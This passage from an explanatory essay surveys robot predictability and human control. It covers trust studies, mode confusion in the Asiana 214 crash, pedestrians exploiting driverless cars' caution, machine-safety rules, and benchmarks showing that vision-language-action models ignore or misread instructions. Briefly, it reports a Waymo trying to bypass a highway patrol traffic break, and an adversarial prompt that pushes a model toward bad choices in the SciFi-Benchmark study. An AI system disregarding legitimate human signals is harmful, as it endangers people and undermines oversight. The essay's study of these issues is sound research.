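Hancock and colleagues used predictability as a search term and classed it as a performance factor, along with reliability, false alarms and failure rates, but they give one figure for the whole group. The longer account of the same analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), cites earlier literature for the claim that people trust a system less when they cannot predict it. It also reports that several of the factors on its list had no data behind them. The pooled figures are therefore evidence that people trust robots that work well, but they don't isolate the effect of predictability. A later update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, kept the three broad categories of human, robot and context and added further factors, but its subject is still trust.

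Nearly all the trust scores in the 2011 analysis came from people rating their own trust once, after a single interaction. As in the laboratory studies of trust, these ratings do not measure what a person could make the robot do.

A more relevant anecdote in the same article concerns SWORD, an armed robot that the American army sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational and would take orders, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe.

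### Mode confusion and automation surprise

A machine can also surprise people when nothing has malfunctioned. In *mode confusion*, the operator believes the machine is in one state when it is in another, so a familiar command has an unexpected effect. Researchers call this an *automation surprise*.

Suppose Marta's robot has an errand mode, in which a raised palm stops it, and a follow mode, in which a raised palm makes it come closer. Her grandson switches it to follow mode and goes home. The next morning the robot rolls towards her with a full teapot, she raises her palm, and it speeds up. An engineer who could see the robot's settings could have predicted exactly this.

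The robot whose direction depended on a full or empty tray also had a hidden state, but Marta knew she was guessing. In mode confusion, she feels sure, so she has no reason to check. The same error can also happen many times in a row. Repeating a signal helps against random mistakes, but if the robot is in the wrong mode all morning, every signal goes wrong in the same way, and repeating it brings the teapot closer instead of correcting the error.

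Aviation has the longest official record of such accidents. A well-documented one is the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, which the US National Transportation Safety Board described in its report of 2014. The aircraft was a Boeing 777 with an autopilot, which steers and controls height, and an autothrottle, which can adjust the engines to hold a chosen speed. The main steps were these:

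1. The crew were making a visual approach and were too high, so the pilot flying wanted to descend faster.
2. He selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set. The altitude they had set was above them, so the aircraft began to climb.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called "hold", in which it no longer controls speed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change.
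4. At 500 feet above the airport the speed had fallen to the intended 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute. The airline's procedures called for the crew to abandon the approach at this point, and they continued.
5. At about 200 feet they realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do it.

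The aircraft hit the sea wall in front of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died. The Safety Board found that the causes included the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of speed, and the pilot unintentionally switching off the automatic speed control. It listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor, and found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described it inadequately. Fatigue and workload also contributed, so mode confusion alone does not explain the crash.

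In one sense the crew had full control, since until the last seconds any of them could have pushed the levers forward and the engines would have responded. They did not do so in time because they expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. The automation was also repeatable, and each response followed from a rule. In the terms of Johnson and colleagues, the system was directable but not observable enough, because the only notice of the mode change was a small label on a display that nobody was reading. A readable plan of the kind Fisac and colleagues designed would have helped only if it also made the mode change hard to miss.

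Accident reports are biased because investigators write them only when something has gone wrong. They leave out flights on which a pilot misread the mode but noticed in time, and flights on which the automation prevented an accident. They can show in detail how a failure happened, but not how common such failures are.

### The crosswalk as a game of chicken

Pilots get training, and Marta has had time to learn her robot's habits. Pedestrians who meet a driverless car have usually had neither, but many know the one fact that matters, that the car will stop for them.

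Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed the consequences with game theory. He treats a crossing without a traffic light as a game of chicken, in which each side does best if the other gives way and both lose badly if neither does. The table below illustrates the argument with invented penalties, where a short wait counts as 1. Each cell lists the pedestrian's penalty first, then the car's.

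| | Car gives way | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes, one in which the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way, and one in which the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. Which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do. If the pedestrian thinks the car will drive on with probability *q*, the expected loss is 1,000 × *q* from crossing and 1 from waiting, so it makes sense to cross only if *q* is below one in a thousand.

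Suppose one human driver in 100 is drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, and being hit counts as a loss of 1,000. The pedestrian's expected loss from crossing is then 10, so the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car fails to stop only one time in 10,000, the expected loss falls to 0.1 and the pedestrian crosses. In Millard-Ball's own model, the pedestrian also yields to the human driver but crosses in front of the self-driving car. He explains in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that the pedestrian knows such a car "will not be drunk or distracted" and will follow the law.

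The argument assumes that pedestrians know which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. With the figures above, if nine cars in ten were driverless but looked like all the others, the average risk would be about 1.09 in a thousand, and a careful pedestrian would still wait. Pedestrians can recognise a robotaxi by the sensors on its roof and the empty driver's seat.

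Millard-Ball thinks that the result could make city centres better places to walk, but that the cars' strategic disadvantage could also slow them down so much in towns that fewer people want them. The predictable response gives the pedestrian a new way to influence the car. She decides whether it stops by stepping off the kerb or staying on it, which is 1 bit of influence that the passenger who paid for the ride does not have.

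### Do pedestrians behave this way?

Results from earlier studies conflict on whether pedestrians are more cautious around driverless cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to convoys of automated trucks, tabulates several of these studies. In an Australian online survey of 493 people, respondents were more inclined to make a risky crossing in front of a driverless car than a human-driven one, and considered it less dangerous. In a French virtual-reality experiment with 30 younger and 30 older people, participants hesitated in front of a driverless car, started later and took longer to cross.

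The survey measured intentions, which people can state without risk, and the experiment measured behaviour towards a kind of car the participants may never have encountered. Both results could hold if people are wary at first and become bolder once they learn that the cars stop. The French study also found a hazard that the two-player game leaves out. When a driverless car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were approaching in the far one, participants accepted shorter gaps, so a car that stops reliably may encourage people to walk in front of other cars that don't.

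If pedestrians learn to push in every time, a car that always yields may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible remedy, a vehicle that usually but not always gives way. As the vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point, the vehicle repeatedly chooses between full and half speed. The choice is partly random, and slowing down becomes more likely, but never certain, as the two get closer.

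In the table above, a pedestrian would wait if the car drove on in slightly more than one in a thousand encounters. Few people would accept a car that deliberately risked killing someone, however rarely. Soni and Fox suggest that a milder penalty, such as the car coming uncomfortably close, could replace the collision, though it would have to happen more often. If the penalty were 10 units instead of the 1,000 for a collision, the car would have to drive on in more than one in ten encounters.

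The test used a real one-person vehicle that moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times, taking small steps to keep their pace similarly slow. A safety operator sat in the vehicle and could cut its power at any moment. In 57 per cent of the moments when the vehicle and pedestrian were on course to meet, the pedestrian went on to pass first.

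The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the meeting point after each round the pedestrian won, and further away after each loss. This pushes the percentage towards a half, so it is not evidence of the natural balance between people and such a car. The trial also did not include a vehicle that always gave way, so it cannot show that sometimes refusing to give way keeps traffic moving.

Soni and Fox then asked how bad a collision would have to seem for people's choices to make sense. In the best fit, a collision was as bad as waiting three seconds. They call this figure surprisingly small, since people facing real traffic should value their safety at something like millions of seconds. The slow speeds probably explain much of the difference, and people may have been avoiding closeness more than injury.

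The three participants who triggered emergency stops all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the safety feature. The vehicle's own program was designed not to give way too easily, but people found that they could count on the emergency stop and took advantage of it.

### Blocking a car on the street

Some people have taken advantage of the cars' caution. Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco*, reported that a crowd surrounded driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, in the city's Marina District shortly before 2 a.m. Several men climbed on top of one car, and at one point three cars stood still. The car that the crowd blocked had no passengers, and it drove on after the police cleared the street.

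SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) relays a New York Times report of an attack in San Francisco in January 2026. A man punched the windows of a Waymo and shouted at its three passengers for about six minutes. They called the company's support line and were told to stay in the car. They had no way to override the car, and the company did not drive it remotely. When the man became distracted and stepped far enough away, the car drove off by itself.

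Standing close reliably kept the car still, and stepping back let it move. In terms of transfer empowerment, he had as much control over its movement as one signal could give him. The passengers could presumably predict the car just as well by the end, but they had no control over its movement, and one of them stopped using Waymo at night.

Another rider in the same report, however, felt safer in a Waymo than he would have with a human driver. Five people on electric bikes had surrounded his car in Los Angeles and demanded that he open up. He felt safer partly because the cameras were recording and partly because a frightened driver might have made him hand over his wallet. Threats don't change the rules the car follows, which can protect a passenger in some situations and leave him stranded in others.

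Other drivers exploit the same caution less dramatically. Users quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) described the cars as too timid to compete for a lane, and one said that "other cars dare to cut in front of it". The robotaxi then brakes hard, which is unpleasant for passengers.

News reports and interviews do not show how often this happens. Journalists write about the man who blocks a car for six minutes and leave out the thousands who let it pass. Robots also influence how people behave. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in stations and similar places, cites early observations of children who discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors, but notes the more common finding that bystanders make room for robots and adapt to their movements. A robot that relies on people giving way has some control over them.

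### Who gets to use a predictable response

If a robot always responds to a signal in the same way, anyone who knows this and can produce the signal can use it to control the robot. Salge and Polani's calculation measures how much a person can influence the robot, but not whether they are entitled to. If Marta's robot stops for every raised palm, her grandson could halt a quarter of her errands for fun. To her, the robot would then behave like the one that refused a quarter of all orders at random.

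One remedy is for the robot to check who is giving the order. Briggs and Scheutz's robot already checks whether the speaker has the authority to give it, and Marta's could recognise her voice or require a word that only she and her daughter know. This works for commands such as "fetch" and "go to the kitchen", which take effect through the robot's own reaction, but not when someone physically blocks the robot's way. A robot that checked somebody's identity before deciding whether to avoid running into them would be dangerous, so the man in front of the Waymo can stop it without proving who he is.

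Designers can therefore let anyone stop the robot but allow only certain people to send it somewhere, change its rules or start it again. This gives strangers the control they most need in an emergency while limiting what else they can do with the robot. But stopping a machine is also a form of control, as the Waymo passengers discovered, and that control becomes more valuable the longer the machine stays stopped.

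A car could also reverse or take another route when somebody blocks it. That would have helped the passengers in San Francisco if the street behind them was clear. However, someone who knew the car would do this could force it in a particular direction as well as stop it. An override for passengers is a harder problem, because a button that made the car drive forward regardless would let a frightened passenger run someone over. A button that made it back away slowly might be acceptable.

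The car also ought to obey some strangers. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes highway patrol officers in California who were slowing traffic so that debris could be cleared from a freeway. A Waymo tried to go round them and stayed back only after they blocked it with their patrol cars. This is one incident, on which Waymo had not commented, but it illustrates the difficulty of authentication outside the home. The car has to recognise legitimate signals from people it has not encountered before, and anything that makes those signals easy to recognise may also make them easy to imitate.

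Waymo has made its cars more assertive. A manager told the Wall Street Journal that this was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. An assertive car is harder to take advantage of, but it is probably also harder to predict for pedestrians who rely on it to stop, including those who are not trying to exploit its caution.

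The remaining reply is that the law, rather than the car, should deal with the problem. Anyone can block a taxi with a human driver by standing in front of it, but most people don't, partly because it is rude and partly because the police may come. Selika Josiah Talbott, a former federal adviser on autonomous vehicles whom Wang interviewed, wants strict enforcement for this reason. Penalties discourage the few people who abuse the car's predictability while letting it remain predictable to everyone, but they come too late for passengers who are already stuck.

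### What machine-safety rules require

Safety rules for machines address some of these questions, but the foreseeable behaviour they cover is mostly that of people. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, requires manufacturers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. If people are likely to lean on Marta's robot, its maker has to consider that, even if the manual forbids it.

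Under the regulation, a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy should also be designed, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. Its control system must not take it beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The first of these duties is close to predictability and the last to corrigibility, though the law imposes them for safety and does not address how many outcomes a user can bring about.

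The regulation requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must normally lock out the others, except for the stop controls, so people at the other positions can still stop the machine but not direct it. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, but a person who merely keeps a robot from moving may not be creating one.

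ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. It has one part on the robot and another on installing it in a workplace. The standard relies on a risk assessment that includes foreseeable misuse. It requires both an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which safety equipment can trigger when somebody comes too close.

Neither text settles the cases from the street, because the ISO standard is for industrial settings and the Machinery Regulation leaves ordinary road vehicles to separate legislation. Factory operators can also decide who comes near their robots, train those people and put up a fence, whereas a robotaxi has to respond safely to anyone who steps off the kerb.

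## Tests of robots controlled by learned models

Machine-safety rules assume that a manufacturer can describe in advance how a machine will behave. This is harder to do for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, because nobody writes down how the robot should respond to a given instruction.

### From pictures and words to movement

A vision-language-action model is a learned model that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Suppose Marta tells a robot that runs on one, "bring me the cup". The software converts the camera image and her sentence into numbers. A large network, first trained on pictures and text, combines these numbers, and the last part of the model produces a short series of movements. The robot carries these out, takes new pictures and repeats the process. In the tests in *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues,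 2026), a model called π0.5 took about 80 milliseconds to produce each series.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *LIBERO-Para* that models differ in how they produce movements. Early models choose movements one piece at a time, as a chatbot chooses words. OpenVLA-OFT produces a whole series at once, and π0.5 uses a separate network that specialises in motion. Engineers adjust all of these models until their output matches recorded demonstrations. If a model learns that "cup" refers to the cup, it does so because this helps it match the recordings.

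Often it hardly helps. *APT* (2026) makes this precise with the same information measure that underlies empowerment. Let *v* be the image, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the demonstrated action:

*I*(*a*; *ℓ*|*v*) = *H*(*a*|*v*) − *H*(*a*|*v*, *ℓ*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ*|*v*)

The instruction can improve the prediction of the action by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If 99 of every 100 demonstrations with a cup on the table come with the instruction "bring the cup" and the other comes with "wipe the table", that uncertainty is 0.08 bits. A model that ignored the instruction would therefore match the demonstrations almost as well as one that followed it.

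*APT* adds that ignoring the words is the simpler solution, so training tends to find it. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) made the same argument earlier. Unlike the inequality, this claim about how training behaves is not proven. The training data cannot be the whole explanation, because *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that models built on different underlying networks varied substantially in how readily they took such shortcuts, even when trained on the same data.

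### When the scene changes

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, divided into four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for very slight changes in where the objects start. A model can therefore score above 90 per cent by repeating what it has memorised.

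*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by changing one thing at a time: the wording, the camera, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the arrangement of objects. This gave 10,030 variants. The table compares two of the models it tested with two from 2026: ABot-M0, which *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated, and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026). The figures are percentages of successful attempts.

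| Model | Standard tasks | Wording changed | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 58.8 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 79.5 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 83.9 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 91.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 |

The standard scores are nearly equal and are of little use for predicting the other results in the table. The newer models have largely closed some gaps, but moving the camera still causes about a third of attempts to fail. Fei and colleagues also found that adding objects to the tabletop hardly affected the performance of several models, while moving the target object greatly reduced it. They conclude that the models had learned where the object usually was.

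More varied training helps robots cope with some changes more than others. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples, its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a changed starting position.

Physical robots, like the simulated ones above, do worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the model π0 succeeded in about 72 per cent of attempts at four household tasks, and its success rate fell by about 14 percentage points when the objects were new to it. The success rate of an older kind of model fell by more than 42 points.

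Such failures are hard for a user to foresee. If Marta's daughter knocks the robot's camera while dusting, the robot may no longer be able to pick up a cup, and Marta would see nothing from her chair to warn her.

### Instructions that make no difference

In the 2025 tests, changing the wording of instructions lowered performance less on average than most other changes. To check whether this was because the models understood different phrasings, Fei and colleagues gave the robot no instruction at all. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on the Object tasks.

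Fang and colleagues repeated the test on all four groups. Again, the figures are percentages of successful attempts:

| Group of tasks | OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, without | π0.5, with instruction | π0.5, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 83.2 | 98.8 | 68.2 |
| Object | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 56.6 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 10.0 | 98.0 | 10.2 |
| Long | 94.5 | 85.0 | 92.4 | 71.6 |

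The Goal tasks are the exception because all ten start from the same scene, so only the words show which one the person wants. A robot that did the same task every time would be right one time in ten, which is about what both models scored. In the other groups, a robot can often work out the task from the scene alone.

Fei and colleagues report a different exception. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT got much worse only on the Long tasks, which they attribute to the need for guidance over many steps. The later result is more convincing because it follows from how the tasks are built and a third study supports it. In that study, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT was given unreadable instructions and succeeded 10 per cent of the time on Goal and 100 per cent on Object.

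*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes empty or garbled instructions as very basic tests. A sensible instruction for a different task is a more informative test. When Fei and colleagues replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup.

Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new, physically possible tasks for familiar scenes. When given a new task, OpenVLA-OFT carried it out in 0.4 per cent of attempts and did the old task instead in 78.6 per cent. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2 and 60.9 per cent.

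The robots may have lacked the skill for some of the new tasks. To measure how much the familiar object contributed to the failures, Fang and colleagues removed it from the scene in one group of tasks. Average success across three models rose from 20 to 40 per cent, so at least some of the failures came from the robots' tendency to revert to the old task.

The same thing happened with a real arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The arm touched the left cup in two of the ten attempts when they asked for it, and the right cup in three of ten. The test was small and the training data was deliberately unbalanced, but a home would produce similar data if Marta asked for tea every day and for her glasses once a month.

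Suppose a robot controlled by a learned model brings its user tea 97.1 per cent of the time when she asks for it, but fetches her glasses only 0.4 per cent of the time when she asks for those. If she only ever wants tea, the robot will look reliable and she will have no way of noticing the problem. The two figures are OpenVLA-OFT's average scores on the standard and the new tasks. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, with an exponent of 2 and no discounting, her power is log₂(0.971² + 0.004²), or −0.08 bits. It would be 0.92 bits if both requests worked 97.1 per cent of the time. If her words had no effect on the robot, their channel capacity would be zero.

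An instruction may fail to steer a robot's arm even when the model has encoded it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examined models that kept moving the arm toward the original target after the instruction changed. Researchers could read the new target from the models' internal activity, and the new instruction affected the predicted movements, but not enough to redirect them.

A robot that can follow valid instructions may also act on invalid ones. In *InstructMove* (2026), π0.5 could use a new description to find the right object, but it often grasped something even when the instruction named no valid target. If Marta asked such a robot for biscuits and there were none, it might bring her another item, such as soap.

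Fang and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new demonstrations. The robot calculates its next movement twice, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

Movement = movement without words + ω × (movement with words − movement without words)

With ω = 1, this is the model's ordinary output. A higher ω gives the words more weight, but the arm becomes inaccurate if ω is too high. The best version uses a separately trained model to calculate the movement without words. With it, π0.5 carried out 21.7 per cent of the new instructions, up from 13.2 per cent, but still did the old task in 36.2 per cent of attempts. Each calculation took 1.7 times as long.

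### Instructions that work only in the right words

When a robot does respond to instructions, it may respond only to certain wordings. Kim and colleagues wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the Goal instructions and tested seven versions of vision-language-action models on them. Every version's success rate fell, by between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.9 to 64.7 per cent and π0.5 from 97.6 to 71.4 per cent.

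Changing the name of the object hurt performance the most, even when the change was only from "stove" to "cooktop". In 80 to 96 per cent of failures, the arm followed a different path from the correct one. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had misidentified the task, and attribute only the remaining failures to clumsy movement.

Changing a single term in an instruction can determine whether a robot carries it out. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time it was told to "switch on the stove", but only 2 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

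This result and the finding that models ignore their instructions come from different tasks, so they need not contradict each other. In many LIBERO-Plus scenes, a model can infer the task from the scene alone and succeed whatever the instruction's wording. Kim and colleagues used only the Goal tasks, where the model has to rely on the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports both patterns in the same model, which followed the instruction when that was the only cue and ignored it when the layout predicted the task.

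Robustness to rewording is also separate from robustness to visual change. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model most robust to the changes in LIBERO-Plus ranked only fourth on paraphrased instructions.

Newer models do better on paraphrases. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that a small model that separates understanding language from controlling movement scored 81.1 per cent on paraphrases, down 10.3 points from 91.4 per cent on the original wording. The drop is small partly because the model started from a lower score.

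Watts and Cui reworded the instructions given to a robot's model without changing the model itself. They tried many phrasings of a few training tasks, had a language model turn the results into ten to twenty rules for rewording, and applied these rules to each new instruction. On tasks that the model π0.5 had been trained on, success rose from 93.6 to 97.8 per cent.

For Marta, a robot that responds to "stove" and never to "hot plate" is repeatable, and she could learn to use it. But she would learn only about the words she has tried. A visitor could not rely on the ordinary meanings of words, because two names for the same thing can have different effects.

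### Rewarding predictable behaviour

Training on demonstrations gives a robot no separate reward for being easy to predict. In reinforcement learning, where a robot learns from a numerical reward, a designer can add one. A natural candidate is a penalty on the *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty per step about what the robot will do next, given what it has done so far:

Score = task reward − *k* × entropy rate

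The weight *k* sets how much task performance the designer will give up for each bit of uncertainty removed. Suppose two routes lead from the kitchen to Marta's chair, and the cat is equally likely to be lying in either one, out of her sight. A clear route takes 60 seconds and one with the cat in it takes 80. A robot that always picks the clear route takes 60 seconds, but Marta can only guess which way it will go, so her uncertainty is 1 bit per trip. A robot that always goes the same way takes 70 seconds on average and leaves no uncertainty. If *k* is equivalent to more than 10 seconds per bit, training favours the fixed route.

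If the robot had been choosing at random between two equally quick routes, the same penalty would have made it predictable without reducing its performance. The loss in performance depends on how much the robot's variation was helping with the task. The robots that Lepers and colleagues rewarded for matching an observer's guesses also lost some performance, because they took slightly longer routes.

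The penalty has a more serious flaw if the calculation leaves out what the person does. Suppose Marta asks for tea half the time and for her glasses the other half. A robot that follows her orders varies by 1 bit per errand, while a robot that always brings tea does not vary. The penalty would therefore favour the robot that ignores her. In the terms of the experiment with the two pilots, it would make the task easier for the spectator but harder for the actor.

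The designer can avoid this by penalising only the uncertainty that remains once her order is known, *H*(*S*|*A*). Both robots then score zero, so the penalty favours neither the robot that ignores her nor the one that obeys. Adding a reward for variety, *H*(*S*), would favour the obedient robot, and the two terms together make up the mutual information that Salge and Polani started from.

### Written rules for robots

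Salge and Polani doubted in 2017 that anyone could build rules stated in language into a robot, but an engineer can now give a language model written rules and ask it to apply them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a set of rules a constitution. They built a test called ASIMOV from pictures of homes and offices and from hospital injury reports.

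Each item describes a situation and an instruction, and the model must decide whether the instruction is undesirable. In one, a caretaker has just mopped a school hallway and must choose between putting up "Wet Floor" signs and leaving without them. The researchers had a language model write sets of rules, called constitutions, from such cases and then revise them by looking for situations where the rules would go wrong. Revision raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, and the best constitution reached 84.3 per cent.

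Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, drew their rules, or constitutions, from 824 works of science fiction and related non-fiction. A language model recalled moments when a machine had to make a decision and proposed alternative decisions, and people marked which ones were acceptable. On 264 labelled answers, the model's judgements matched people's 79.4 per cent of the time without a constitution and 95.8 per cent with one. With a prompt designed to push the model into bad choices, the constitution raised agreement from 23.3 to 92.3 per cent.

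The labels cover only cases in which people reached a consensus, which makes agreement easier. Many of the fictional decisions are also clear-cut, such as whether to launch a nuclear strike. The researchers say their rules are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

Written rules could in principle make a robot's refusals predictable to Marta, but one of the science-fiction constitutions has 128 entries, more than she could keep in mind. She would also have to guess how the model applies them. Even with the best score on ASIMOV, the model differed from people's judgement in about one case in six.

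A robot can also act wrongly when its model judges a description correctly. The model can answer that a soft toy does not belong on a hot stove while the robot's arm puts it there, because the camera missed the stove or the part that controls movement followed a familiar path. The robots that registered a new target but still reached for the old one failed in a similar way. ASIMOV measures whether the model recognises a bad instruction, but Marta's safety also depends on every later step.

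### What a test without people leaves out

The Goal tasks come closest to measuring control, because the same scene can lead to ten different results. If OpenVLA-OFT succeeded equally often on all ten tasks, Heitzig and Potham's formula would give a person 3.26 bits with the original instructions, log₂(10 × 0.979²), and 2.07 bits with paraphrases. If it did the same task every time, as it may have done without an instruction, the person would have 0 bits. The success rates for Spatial, Object and Long cannot be used in this calculation, because those tests pair each scene with the task the model has learned to expect there.

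Even on the Goal tasks, these figures apply to someone who speaks once, in words a researcher has chosen. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), one language model wrote the alternative instructions and another checked them. One of these instructions was to "retrieve" a black bowl that stood between a plate and a ramekin and "settle it onto the plate". Marta would be more likely to point and say "no, the other bowl".

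The tests may understate the control a user would have in practice. If "hot plate" did nothing, she would try "stove", and after a week she might use only the words that worked. The tests may also overstate her control, because she would not know beforehand which requests the robot had learned. In a familiar scene, she could think the robot was following her request when it was only doing what it usually does there. A simulator that checks where the bowl ended up does not record what she expected or whether she changed her mind.

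LIBERO also gives the robot a single instruction at the start of each attempt, and nobody changes it or interrupts. A success rate of 98 per cent therefore does not show what the arm would do if Marta said "stop" while it was moving.
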